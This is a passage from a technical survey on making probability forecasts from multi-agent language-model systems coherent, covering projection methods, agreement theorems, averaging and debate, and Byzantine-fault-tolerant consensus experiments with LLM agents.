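‖*y* − *z*‖² ≤ ‖*x* − *z*‖² − ‖*x* − *y*‖².

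If *z* satisfies every constraint, each repair that changes the numbers brings them closer to *z*. One repair can partly undo another, but the numbers can't return to an earlier set of values. This holds even if the network has loops.

The result is coherent only if the list of constraints is complete. If the list for the three cafés requires only that the subagents agree about each café, their tables already satisfy it, and projection leaves the 0.8s unchanged. Adding the inequality that caps their sum at 2 reduces each to 0.667, which is coherent. In a large network with many loops, the full list of these inequalities can be too long to write down.

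### Finding the nearest coherent point

Cyclic projection can stop at a coherent point that is farther from the original numbers than necessary. Suppose we apply the attendance constraint first in the prize example. Ana's chance of winning (0.7) and her chance of attending (0.4) both become 0.55. The finalists' chances of winning then total 1.45, so each loses 0.15, which leaves 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Both constraints now hold, so the process stops with Ana's chance of attending still at 0.55. The squared distance from the original numbers is 0.158, compared with 0.126 for the limit in the table. The increase in Ana's chance of attending was right when her chance of winning was 0.7, but too large once that chance fell to 0.40.

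The Boyle–Dykstra method stores the latest correction for each constraint and undoes it before repairing that constraint again. In the example, undoing the correction changes Ana's chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.55 and her chance of attending from 0.55 to 0.40. The new repair sets both to 0.475. After successive full rounds, her chance of winning is 0.40, 0.45 and 0.458, approaching 0.46.

At every stage, the original numbers equal the current ones plus the stored corrections. In the limit, each correction is at right angles to the boundary of its constraint, which is the condition for the limit to be the nearest point to the original numbers. Ana's chance of winning falls by 0.24, of which 0.18 corrects the total and 0.06 corrects the attendance mismatch.

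Kotawala applies this method to systems of modules, treating each module's coherent set as one constraint and the relations between modules as another. Relations involving totals usually need only one step, and the repeated cycles matter mainly for "and" and "or" relations. In Kotawala's experiments on mutually exclusive outcomes, a repair took about a millisecond and eliminated incoherence that prompting only reduced.

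### Constraints that contradict one another

These guarantees fail if no set of probabilities satisfies every constraint. Suppose one document states that the prize will have exactly one winner, and another states exactly two. The finalists' probabilities must then sum to both 1 and 2. Cyclic projection alternates forever between (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.83, 0.63, 0.53). The Boyle–Dykstra method alternates between the same points, and its stored correction for each finalist grows by 0.33 every round. A program can detect the contradiction by monitoring that growth, or check for contradictions before it starts by using a linear program.

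Another option is to project onto each constraint separately, average the results and repeat. This minimises the total squared distance to the constraints and settles at (0.67, 0.47, 0.37), which sums to 1.5. That result is wrong under either document, so somebody still has to find out how many winners there will be.

### Sheaf diffusion

Sheaf diffusion also spreads its corrections over many small steps, but every node moves at once and uses only its neighbours' data. Hanks, Riess and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Multi-agent Coordination over Cellular Sheaves*, use it as a starting point for coordinating groups of robots. A cellular sheaf gives each node a list of numbers, and gives each edge two linear maps that translate its nodes' lists into a common form. Write *F*ᵢⱼ for the map from node *i* to its edge with *j*. The nodes then change according to

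d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −Σ over neighbours *j* of *F*ᵢⱼᵀ (*F*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ − *F*ⱼᵢ *x*ⱼ).

The expression in brackets is the mismatch on the edge. From any starting point, the numbers converge to the nearest state in which the two translations agree on every edge.

For the merger subagents, the maps would add up table entries to get the probabilities that the merger closes and that it doesn't. Suppose the legal subagent's usual table gives a 0.6 probability of closing and the finance subagent gives 0.3. Diffusion brings both to 0.45 and, in doing so, subtracts 0.075 from each of the legal subagent's two entries for closing. The larger entry falls from 0.55 to 0.475, but "not approved and closes" falls from 0.05 to −0.025, which is not a valid probability. This can happen because linear diffusion enforces equations but ignores the inequalities that keep probabilities from being negative.

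Hanks and colleagues' full method lets each node have its own constraints, which could include those inequalities. If the nodes' objective functions and the penalties for mismatch are all convex, the whole problem is convex. Without convexity the process can diverge, as it does if the penalty shrinks as neighbours move apart.

Even with the inequalities, diffusion achieves only local consistency, so it would leave the café tables unchanged.

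### When a repair improves accuracy

The inequality used to prove that projection converges also gives a guarantee about accuracy. Let *z* be the true probabilities, or the actual outcomes written as ones and zeros. If *z* satisfies the constraints, projection reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance it moves the numbers. In the prize example, the reduction is at least 0.126.

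| Outcome | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana attends and wins | 0.860 | 0.734 |
| Ana attends, Ben wins | 1.260 | 1.014 |
| Ana stays away, Ben wins | 1.060 | 0.934 |
| Ana attends and shares the prize with Ben | 0.860 | 1.094 |

In the last row the constraint of a single winner is false, and the repair makes the forecasts worse.

The guarantee applies only to the total. If Ana wins, the forecast of her victory has worsened, falling from 0.7 to 0.46, while the other three numbers have improved by more. This loss matters if the user cares mainly about Ana, or if her 0.7 came from the only module with good information.

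Kotawala tested the repair on forecasting questions with known outcomes, using answers assembled from four language models. It lowered the Brier score by 0.0137 for pairs of opposites, 0.0076 for "and" relations and 0.0048 for sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. For "or" relations, it raised the score by 0.0027 (*p* = 0.07). Kotawala attributes this to a few questions whose recorded outcomes didn't fit the assumed relation, though a difference that small could also be chance. Across all relations, the Brier score fell by 0.054 for the quarter of forecasts with the largest residuals, but didn't measurably improve for the half with the smallest.

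Researchers had applied the same idea to human forecasters much earlier. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd, Osherson and colleagues considered panels whose members each judge only some of the events. They looked for the coherent probabilities closest to all the judgments, and kept the calculation manageable by repairing small groups of related events in turn. Wang, Kulkarni, Poor and Osherson (2011) used a version that gave more weight to judges whose estimates were more coherent or closer to the consensus. They applied it to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 American presidential election, from about 16,000 people.

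Weights change how much each module's number is corrected. If Ana's module counts twice as much as each of the other two, repairing the total gives 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16, instead of the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 produced by equal weights. The accuracy guarantee then applies to the weighted error, so its usefulness depends on how well the weights are chosen.

### Constraint solvers for language models' answers

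Early methods for repairing language models' answers mostly dealt with yes-or-no questions. BeliefBank (Kassner et al., 2021) stored a model's answers about animals and plants, along with constraints linking them. It passed both to a weighted MaxSAT solver, which looks for the set of answers that minimizes the total weight of violated constraints and changed answers. It also added relevant stored beliefs to the prompt when asking the model new questions.

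Suppose a model answers that whales are mammals, with weight 0.9, and that they lay eggs, with weight 0.6. A constraint that mammals don't lay eggs has weight 0.8. The solver correctly reverses the answer about eggs, because that gives up the least weight. With the same weights for a platypus, it would also reverse the answer about eggs, which was right. Even true constraints don't guarantee an improvement, because the solver may reverse a right answer to keep a wrong one that the model gave with more confidence.

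BeliefBank needed its constraints in advance, whereas ConCoRD, from Mitchell and colleagues in 2022, estimated them. It generated several candidate answers to each question, used a separate model to judge which answers supported or contradicted each other, and had a solver choose the best combination. In 2023 Kassner and colleagues followed BeliefBank with REFLEX, which asks the model for reasons for and against each answer and resolves contradictions across the whole network of reasons. It raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing overall accuracy.

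The accuracy guarantee for projection does not hold if the estimated constraints are wrong. Kotawala's method avoids this by requiring an explicit list of constraints, which a designer can often take from the declared output formats of an agent system. When the relations are implicit in free-form transcripts, something must first extract them. Kotawala suggests classifiers like ConCoRD's as one possible component, but regards a complete method as an open problem.

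## Does exchanging opinions bring agents to a common and well-informed belief?

A constraint solver corrects the modules' numbers from outside, regardless of why they differ. Modules can also exchange opinions and revise them. Economists have shown when such an exchange must end in agreement, but agents can agree without having pooled what they know.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A person's prior is the probabilities they assign before receiving any private evidence, and their posterior for an event is the probability they assign to it afterward. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

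It isn't enough for each person to know the other's number. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of four lockers in a row, and the question is whether it is in one of the end lockers, 1 or 4. Nora has learned which half of the row it is in, and Sam has looked in locker 4. The parcel is in fact in locker 1. Nora knows that it is in 1 or 2, so she says 1/2, while Sam has ruled out only locker 4, so he says 1/3. Each can work out the other's number in advance. Nora knows that Sam found locker 4 empty, and Sam knows that Nora would say 1/2 whichever half she had been told. But their posteriors aren't common knowledge. For all Sam knows, the parcel is in locker 3, and in that case Nora couldn't tell whether he had found it in locker 4. (Aumann gives this example with abstract states instead of lockers.)

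To prove this, let *E* be the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge. Nora's evidence divides *E* into separate pieces, one for each thing she might have learned. If it is common knowledge that her posterior is *q*₁, the event has probability *q*₁ within every piece, and therefore within *E*. The same argument for Sam gives *q*₂. Because they share a prior, the event has only one probability given *E*, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

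The argument also assumes that each person knows what kinds of evidence the other might have received, and that both update correctly. Two instances of one model may have nearly the same prior, since they have the same weights. They are less likely to update correctly, because even irrelevant details in a context can shift a model's forecasts.

### Announcing numbers in turn

Agents can make their posteriors common knowledge by talking. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved that two such agents who take turns announcing their current probabilities will agree after finitely many steps. In the locker example, the conversation goes as follows.

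| Speaker | Number | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say this in any case |
| Sam | 1/3 | Locker 4 is empty |
| Nora | 1/2 | The parcel is in the left half; otherwise she would now know it was in locker 3 and say 0 |
| Sam | 1/2 | They agree |

An announcement may let the listener distinguish possibilities it couldn't before. If there are finitely many possibilities, this can happen only finitely many times. Once neither agent could learn anything new from an announcement, both posteriors are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem. *Knowledge, consensus and communication* (Krasucki, 1988) gives a limit of *k* + *l* rounds, where *k* and *l* are the numbers of different observations the two agents could have made.

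Nora's second "1/2" was informative even though she had said it before. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example in which two rational agents between them say 1/4 four times in a row and then both move to 3/4. More generally, any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a rational dialogue, as long as nobody contradicts an agent who claims certainty. So an orchestrator that stops a discussion as soon as two answers match may stop it too early.

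### The two coins

Agents can also agree on a number that leaves out most of what they know. Ada and Baz, for example, each see one of two independent tosses of a fair coin. If they are asked how likely it is that the tosses match, both say 0.5, because the toss they haven't seen is equally likely to be heads or tails. Neither learns anything from the other's answer, and their agreement is common knowledge from the start. Yet if they told each other what they saw, they would know whether the tosses match, and each one's squared error would fall from 0.25 to zero.

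Agents can make the same mistake while sounding confident. In an example from *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), two agents each hold one bit and forecast whether the bits match. Both know whether the bits were generated to match 90% of the time or to differ 90% of the time, so they immediately agree on a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Their forecast is calibrated, but it favors the wrong answer one time in ten, an error they could have avoided by comparing bits.

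In both examples, each agent's observation is worth much more in combination with the other's. Agreement is a better sign of accuracy when observations are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other, as with two thermometers in the same room. The condition has to be fairly strong, because even the example with the 90% bits satisfies a weak version of it. It does so because most of the value comes from knowing how the bits were generated, which both agents know.

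### How much the agents must say

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two agents who take turns announcing their probabilities will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be within ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) messages. Agreement within 0.1 with 90% probability therefore takes at most 1,000 messages, however much evidence the agents have. The bound grows at the same rate if each message is only two bits long.

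The proof follows the average of an agent's squared forecast over all the possible worlds. After Sam hears Nora's number, his information includes it, and it follows that

average of Sam's² − average of Nora's² = average of (Sam's − Nora's)².

So as long as they differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, because a probability can't, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

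These agents combine their evidence instead of averaging their opinions. Suppose Bob gives some event a 5% chance, and Alice then tells him that she gives it 90%. Aaronson shows that Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Computing such updates can be very slow. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/ε⁶, which he calls impractical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes methods that take only polynomial time and make no assumptions about how the evidence arises.

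### Three or more agents

Agents in a large group often talk in pairs, and the rest can't hear them. Parikh and Krasucki extended the agreement theorem to this case. They require a fair protocol, which means that a chain of agents leads from any agent to any other, with each agent in the chain sending messages to the next forever.

Aaronson's average squares show why this works for probabilities. Once nobody is learning anything new, every listener already knows what the speaker will say. The average square then can't fall along an arrow from speaker to listener, and it rises if the two agents ever differ. Since the arrows lead back to the first agent, it can't have risen anywhere, so everyone must agree.

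Other kinds of messages may never produce agreement. For two agents, it is enough that messages follow the sure-thing principle, which says that an agent who would send the same message in either of two cases also sends it when unsure which case holds. Krasucki gives a counterexample showing that this is not enough for three agents. In a simple case of the same kind, three subagents study a company's profits, debts and orders, and each knows two of the three facts. Each may pass on only the fact that ranks higher under a shared rule, which puts debts above profits, profits above orders, and orders above debts.

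| Subagent | Knows | Sends | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Profits and orders | Profits | Second |
| Second | Profits and debts | Debts | Third |
| Third | Debts and orders | Orders | First |

Every subagent receives a fact that it already has, so they can keep exchanging messages forever without learning anything, and they never send the same message. Krasucki's remedy is a stronger condition, roughly that the message for two cases combined must lie strictly between the messages for each. Probabilities meet this condition because the probability given "one case or the other" is a weighted average of the probabilities given each case.

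The agents must also know who talks to whom. Tsakas and Voorneveld (2011), in *On consensus through communication without a commonly known protocol*, show that very little private information about the protocol can prevent consensus forever. This is a concern for systems in which an orchestrator decides during a run which subagents to consult. An earlier paper, *Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus*, shows that even a fair protocol may not make the agents' signals common knowledge. It recommends that each agent also pass on the latest signal it has heard of from everyone else. Crescenzi (2021), in *Learning to agree over large state spaces*, shows that agents will reach consensus even with infinitely many possibilities if communication also goes both ways, though this may take more than an infinite sequence of rounds.

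### DeGroot averaging

Morris DeGroot's *Reaching a Consensus* (1974) describes a much simpler rule, in which agents just average the numbers they hear. Agent *i* gives agent *j* a fixed weight *w*ᵢⱼ, the weights that *i* gives sum to one, and in each round

*p*ᵢ(new) = Σ over *j* of *w*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ.

The agents reach consensus from any starting numbers if and only if, after some number of rounds, at least one agent's starting number has positive weight in every agent's current number. This condition holds if information can travel from every agent to every other and at least one agent gives some weight to its own number. It fails for two agents who each adopt the other's number in every round. If they start at 0.2 and 0.8, they swap those numbers forever.

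To find the consensus, look for final weights π that sum to one and satisfy

πⱼ = Σ over *i* of πᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ.

With these weights, the average of the agents' numbers stays the same from round to round, so the consensus equals the average of the opening numbers. An agent's final weight depends on who listens to it and how much influence those listeners have, not on the agent's evidence.

If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely at first, an agent that has seen *h* heads in *n* tosses should give heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next toss. Suppose an orchestrator has seen one toss, which came up heads, and says 0.667. Each of two subagents has seen eight other tosses, one of which came up heads, and says 0.2. The subagents hear only the orchestrator, the orchestrator hears both subagents, and every agent gives equal weight to all the numbers it has, including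 its own.

| Round | Orchestrator | Each subagent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.407 | 0.394 |
| 3 | 0.399 | 0.401 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The final weights are 3/7 for the orchestrator and 2/7 for each subagent, so the orchestrator's single toss counts for one and a half times as much as a subagent's eight. Together the agents have seen three heads in 17 tosses, which makes the well-informed answer 4/19, or 0.21. If Bayesian agents knew how many tosses each had seen, they could reach this answer by working out the number of heads behind each forecast. But a forecast alone doesn't show how many tosses it is based on. As Aumann points out, a forecast of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four.

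### What averaging preserves

If all the agents answer the same questions and each agent uses the same weights for every question, each round of DeGroot averaging keeps coherent forecasts coherent, because the set of coherent forecasts is convex.

Averaging opinions can produce inconsistent beliefs if the weights vary by question. Suppose one agent gives a merger a 0.8 chance of closing and a 0.2 chance of not closing, while another gives 0.4 and 0.6. A third agent averages their opinions, giving the first agent 75% of the weight on closing but only 25% on not closing. It ends up with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, which sum to 1.2 instead of 1. A designer who weights each subagent by its record on each type of question could easily cause this problem.

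An average of the agents' opinions can be coherent and still fail to use all their information, even when the agents exchange full tables. Suppose Ada saw heads on the first coin and Baz saw tails on the second.

| First coin, second coin | Ada | Baz | Average | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
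| Tails, tails | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The average still gives the coins a 0.5 chance of matching. Multiplying the tables instead leaves only the combination that both agents think possible. Multiplying is correct in this case because all four combinations were equally likely at first and the two observations were independent.

### Non-Bayesian social learning

In a family of models called non-Bayesian social learning, agents multiply beliefs in a similar way. In each round, an agent receives new private evidence and updates on it by Bayes' rule. It then takes a weighted geometric mean of its own distribution and its neighbours', and rescales the result to sum to one. In terms of log-odds, this is DeGroot averaging with new evidence added in every round.

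If agents keep receiving fresh evidence, every agent's belief in the truth converges to 1 under four conditions: information can reach everyone, no hypothesis starts with zero probability, no single observation is decisive, and for each false hypothesis, at least one agent's evidence can distinguish it from the truth. An agent's position in the network still affects how much its evidence counts, but this mainly changes how fast the agents learn, because the evidence favours the truth on average and keeps accumulating.

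The geometric mean has to be taken over the whole distribution at once. Suppose two agents assign probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) to three mutually exclusive outcomes. Taking the geometric mean of the odds separately for each outcome gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to 0.9 instead of 1.

*Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues) tests whether language models behave this way. Networks of 12 and 23 agents, all running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had to work out which of three films a set of tags described. In each of 15 rounds, an agent revised its probabilities after seeing a new tag, and again after seeing its neighbours' probabilities. The researchers made the tags harder to use in the larger network by splitting some into single words and occasionally supplying one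 from the wrong film. They ran each experiment ten times.

For comparison, they asked the model in fresh contexts what each tag implied about the film, then put the answers into the formula with equal weights for all neighbours. The agents' beliefs closely followed the formula's predictions, and the average gap between beliefs and predictions stayed roughly level over the 15 rounds. In both networks, the agents settled on the right film.

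That is encouraging, but the right film was *Pulp Fiction* both times, and the researchers don't report whether ordinary averaging would have fitted as well. The agents also answered only one question, so the experiment doesn't test coherence between questions.

Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks*, use an averaging model to decide whose opinions each agent should consider. They measure an agent's belief by the probability the model gave its answer when generating it. A discussion ends early only if more than two-thirds of the agents agree and those agents hold more than 80% of the total belief. Otherwise, the method pairs uncertain agents with confident opponents, or appoints the most confident agents as leaders. With seven agents and at most three rounds, it beat the best earlier results by 2.23% on harder mathematics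 problems and by 3.95% on the harder tasks in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The averaging model predicts that agents will converge, but not that they will converge on the right answer, so these test results are the only evidence that the method improves accuracy.

### Does debate help?

In a typical multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a majority vote decides the final answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the debate and how much from the vote. They ran five agents on seven benchmarks and compared debates with a vote on the agents' first answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

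| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Everyone sees everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Everyone sees everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Each sees only some others, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| A central agent combines answers, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The gap in Qwen's averages comes mostly from a test of simple arithmetic, on which the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Without that test, the two are almost level. With Llama, the debate's deficit is spread over more of the benchmarks. With a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the vote and the best debates were again about level on the two benchmarks tested. All these models are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, which may be better at recognising a good argument.

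Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of belief. An agent's belief in the correct answer is *p*, and it holds this belief as firmly as if it had already seen *S* answers. It then reads *n* answers, of which *c* are correct, and counts them as evidence:

*p*(new) = (*S* · *p* + *c*)/(*S* + *n*).

If the agents it reads have an average belief of *p* in the correct answer, the expected value of *c* is *n* · *p*, and the expected new belief is *p* again. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Debate may move some agents toward the correct answer and others away from it, but on average it doesn't change their belief in that answer. In the experiments, the agents' average individual accuracy did stay nearly the same from round to round.

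Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even if each agent's accuracy stays the same. Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority vote is then right about 84% of the time. If debate leaves each agent right 70% of the time but makes all five give the same answer, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

The martingale result assumes that other agents' answers are further draws from beliefs that are, on average, no better than those of the agent reading them, and that the arguments behind the answers have no effect. A Bayesian's forecast is also a martingale from the Bayesian's own point of view, but evidence still raises the belief in whatever is true, on average. For example, when Ada and Baz multiply their tables, their belief in the right combination goes from 0.5 to 1. Debate could help in the same way if agents had different evidence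 and shared it. Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, and a two-round debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, against 82.4% for the vote. But the difference is only five questions, and the roles gave the agents different instructions without giving them different facts.

The researchers also tried to steer debates towards correct answers. When they stopped any agent that had given the correct answer from changing it, Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%, but this requires knowing the answer in advance. They also tested two practical versions that relied on the majority instead. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, with averages between 74% and 76%, but neither did as well as voting at the start.

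## What do consensus and replication algorithms guarantee, and do language-model agents achieve it?

If agents are still divided after a debate, the orchestrator needs a way to settle on one answer. Since about 1980, computer scientists have studied a stricter version of this problem, in which computers must all make the same decision even if some crash or send false messages. For example, when money moves between two banks, either both banks' databases must record the transfer or both must discard it.

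The University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* gives three requirements for a consensus algorithm. Agreement means that all working agents decide on the same value, validity means that a working agent proposed that value, and termination means that every working agent decides in finite time. Any two are easy to satisfy together. Agents that always answer "no" satisfy agreement and termination, but not validity if no working agent proposed "no". Agents that each keep their own proposal satisfy validity and termination, and agents that never decide can't violate agreement or validity.

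### When one agent may crash

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee consensus if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one agent may crash. The other agents can't distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one, so they may wait for it forever, or go ahead without it when it is still working and has decided differently.

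A state of the system is open if either decision, 0 or 1, is still possible. The proof first shows that some starting state is open. If none were, the proposals alone would always settle the decision. Consider a row of starting states that runs from "everyone proposes 0" to "everyone proposes 1", with one agent's proposal changing at each step. Somewhere in the row, two neighboring states that differ in only one agent's proposal would lead to different decisions. But if that agent crashes before sending anything, the others can't tell the two states apart and must decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.

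The second part shows that unlucky timing can keep the system open forever. Given an open state and any undelivered message, some order of events delivers the message and leaves the state open. Otherwise the decision would at some point depend on what a single agent did next, and if that agent crashed, the others could never decide. Repeating this for each message gives a run in which every message eventually arrives but no agent ever decides.

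Fischer and colleagues' result doesn't rule out consensus in practice, because algorithms can avoid it by assuming a limit on delays, or by using random choices and requiring termination only with probability 1. An orchestrator that gives its subagents a deadline assumes such a limit, and in effect treats any subagent that misses the deadline as crashed.

### When some agents send false messages

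A Byzantine agent may do anything, including lie. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals around a besieged city can communicate only by messenger. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the commander's order.

Three generals can't do this if one is a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages as before, so he again has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

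Four generals can cope with one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered, and each follows the majority of the three versions they have. If the commander is loyal, at least two of the versions are correct. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. In general, *N* agents can tolerate *B* Byzantine ones only if

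*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1.

To see why, suppose an algorithm worked for 3*B* generals with *B* traitors. If three generals each simulated *B* of them, the algorithm would also work for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible.

The argument depends on a traitor's ability to misreport an order. Lamport and colleagues show that if generals sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge, the problem is solvable with any number of traitors. A log that shows every subagent the original messages would give much the same protection, since a faulty subagent couldn't misquote the orchestrator, though it could still be wrong.

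### Discarding extreme values

When agents are choosing a number, it may be enough for their numbers to end up close together. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) gives a simple method for this. In each round, every agent sends its number to all the others, discards the *B* lowest and *B* highest of the numbers it holds, and averages a selection of the rest.

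Suppose three honest agents hold 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a faulty agent sends each of them a different number. With *B* = 1, the filter leaves each honest agent with two numbers, which the agent averages.

| Honest agent's number | Faulty agent sends | Left after the filter | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.45 |

The gap between the highest and lowest honest numbers has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2. Dolev and colleagues prove that it at least halves in every round if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1. The new numbers also stay within the range of the honest agents' old ones. A number below that range could pass the filter only if at least *B* + 1 numbers were below the range, but only the *B* faulty agents can send such numbers. With plain averaging, by contrast, the faulty agent could pull the honest agents' averages up to 1 by saying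 1 in every round.

A version of the filter works even when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, provided that fewer than a fifth of the agents are faulty. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns exact agreement.

### Can language-model agents agree on a number?

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents on an easy version of the consensus problem. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer any particular result. In each round, it sent everyone a proposal and a justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The researchers counted a run as valid consensus if it ended by a vote and every honest agent had settled on the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

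The first 600 runs had no faulty agents and every message arrived on time, so neither classical limit applied. The rule "adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round" would have succeeded every time, but the agents reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of runs.

| Runs without faulty agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
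| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that faulty agents may exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, no warning | 75.4% |

Most failures were timeouts. When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four faulty agents to eight honest ones, consensus became even rarer, but the faulty agents mainly prevented a decision and seldom caused a bad one. They were also weaker than the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem, because they had to send everyone the same message.

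Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether the classical filter helps. They ran 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B and added faulty agents that tried to pull some of the honest ones towards 0 and others towards 50. With six faulty agents, the total of 21 satisfies *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1, so a suitable algorithm for reaching agreement exists. Without the filter, the honest agents didn't agree in any of 30 such runs, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. When a program removed the *B* lowest and *B* highest proposals before the agents saw them, the honest agents agreed in nearly all runs.

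The filter seems to help even when there are no lies to remove. In ten runs with no faulty agents, the agents agreed six times without a filter, but they agreed all ten times with one that discarded the six highest and six lowest numbers. The remaining numbers are close together, which presumably makes it easier for each agent to choose the same one. The filter added little on a network where some agents couldn't talk to each other directly, because the agents there already agreed in most runs with up to four faulty agents, even without it.

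These results are less general than the theorem about the filter. The theorem requires agents to combine the remaining numbers by a fixed formula, but in these experiments the model chose the next number. The faulty agents also made extreme proposals, which the filter removes, and Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could evade it by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals. Their "valid consensus" means only that the honest agents ended on the same number, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses a related filter and has the receiving agent judge how much confidence each message deserves, so a faulty agent can't gain influence by claiming certainty.

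### Stronger models and larger groups

Nobody appears to have rerun either experiment with a leading model. The closest test is *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), whose task is harder in one respect. In it, 36 agents had 50 rounds to agree on red or blue, and each agent saw only its neighbours' choices. Half the agents earned more if the group chose red and half if it chose blue, but no agent earned anything unless the choice was unanimous.

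ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached consensus in 129 of 180 games. Under the same six conditions, six older open models reached it in only 2 of 1,080. The stronger model's results still depended on the shape of the network.

| Network | Consensus without messages | Consensus with messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few highly connected agents | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Clusters with many shortcuts between them | 23 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
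| Nine groups of four, with one link between adjacent groups | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

ChatGPT's agents mostly copied the majority of their neighbours, which explains the zero result. If one group of four is all red and the next is all blue, every agent already agrees with most of its neighbours, so copying the majority changes nothing. Messages helped because the agents used them to describe what their neighbours could not see. Two of the open models, one with only three billion parameters, reached consensus in nearly every game once their messages went to the whole group. Some of the failures therefore came from the communication channels rather than the models' abilities.

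*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes a result by De Marzo, Castellano and García that may help to explain why large groups do worse. Let *m* be the majority's lead, the share of agents with one opinion minus the share with the other. An agent that sees its peers' opinions adopts the first one with probability

½(1 + tanh(β*m*)),

where β measures how strongly the model follows majorities. If every agent does this, the average lead in the next round is tanh(β*m*), which is about β*m* when the lead is small. With β = 1.5, a lead of 0.10 grows to about 0.15, while with β = 0.8 it shrinks to 0.08. The group therefore aligns on one opinion only if β is greater than 1. For some models, β falls as the group grows, and beyond a critical size no majority can establish itself. More capable models tend to have larger critical sizes, with a correlation of about 0.75 between size and score on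 MMLU.

This formula does not include whether the opinion is true. A small lead grows for the same reason that a slight tilt in the messages moved the four linked villages to 0.947, and it can grow just as easily when the opinion is false.

### Deciding when an agreement is stable

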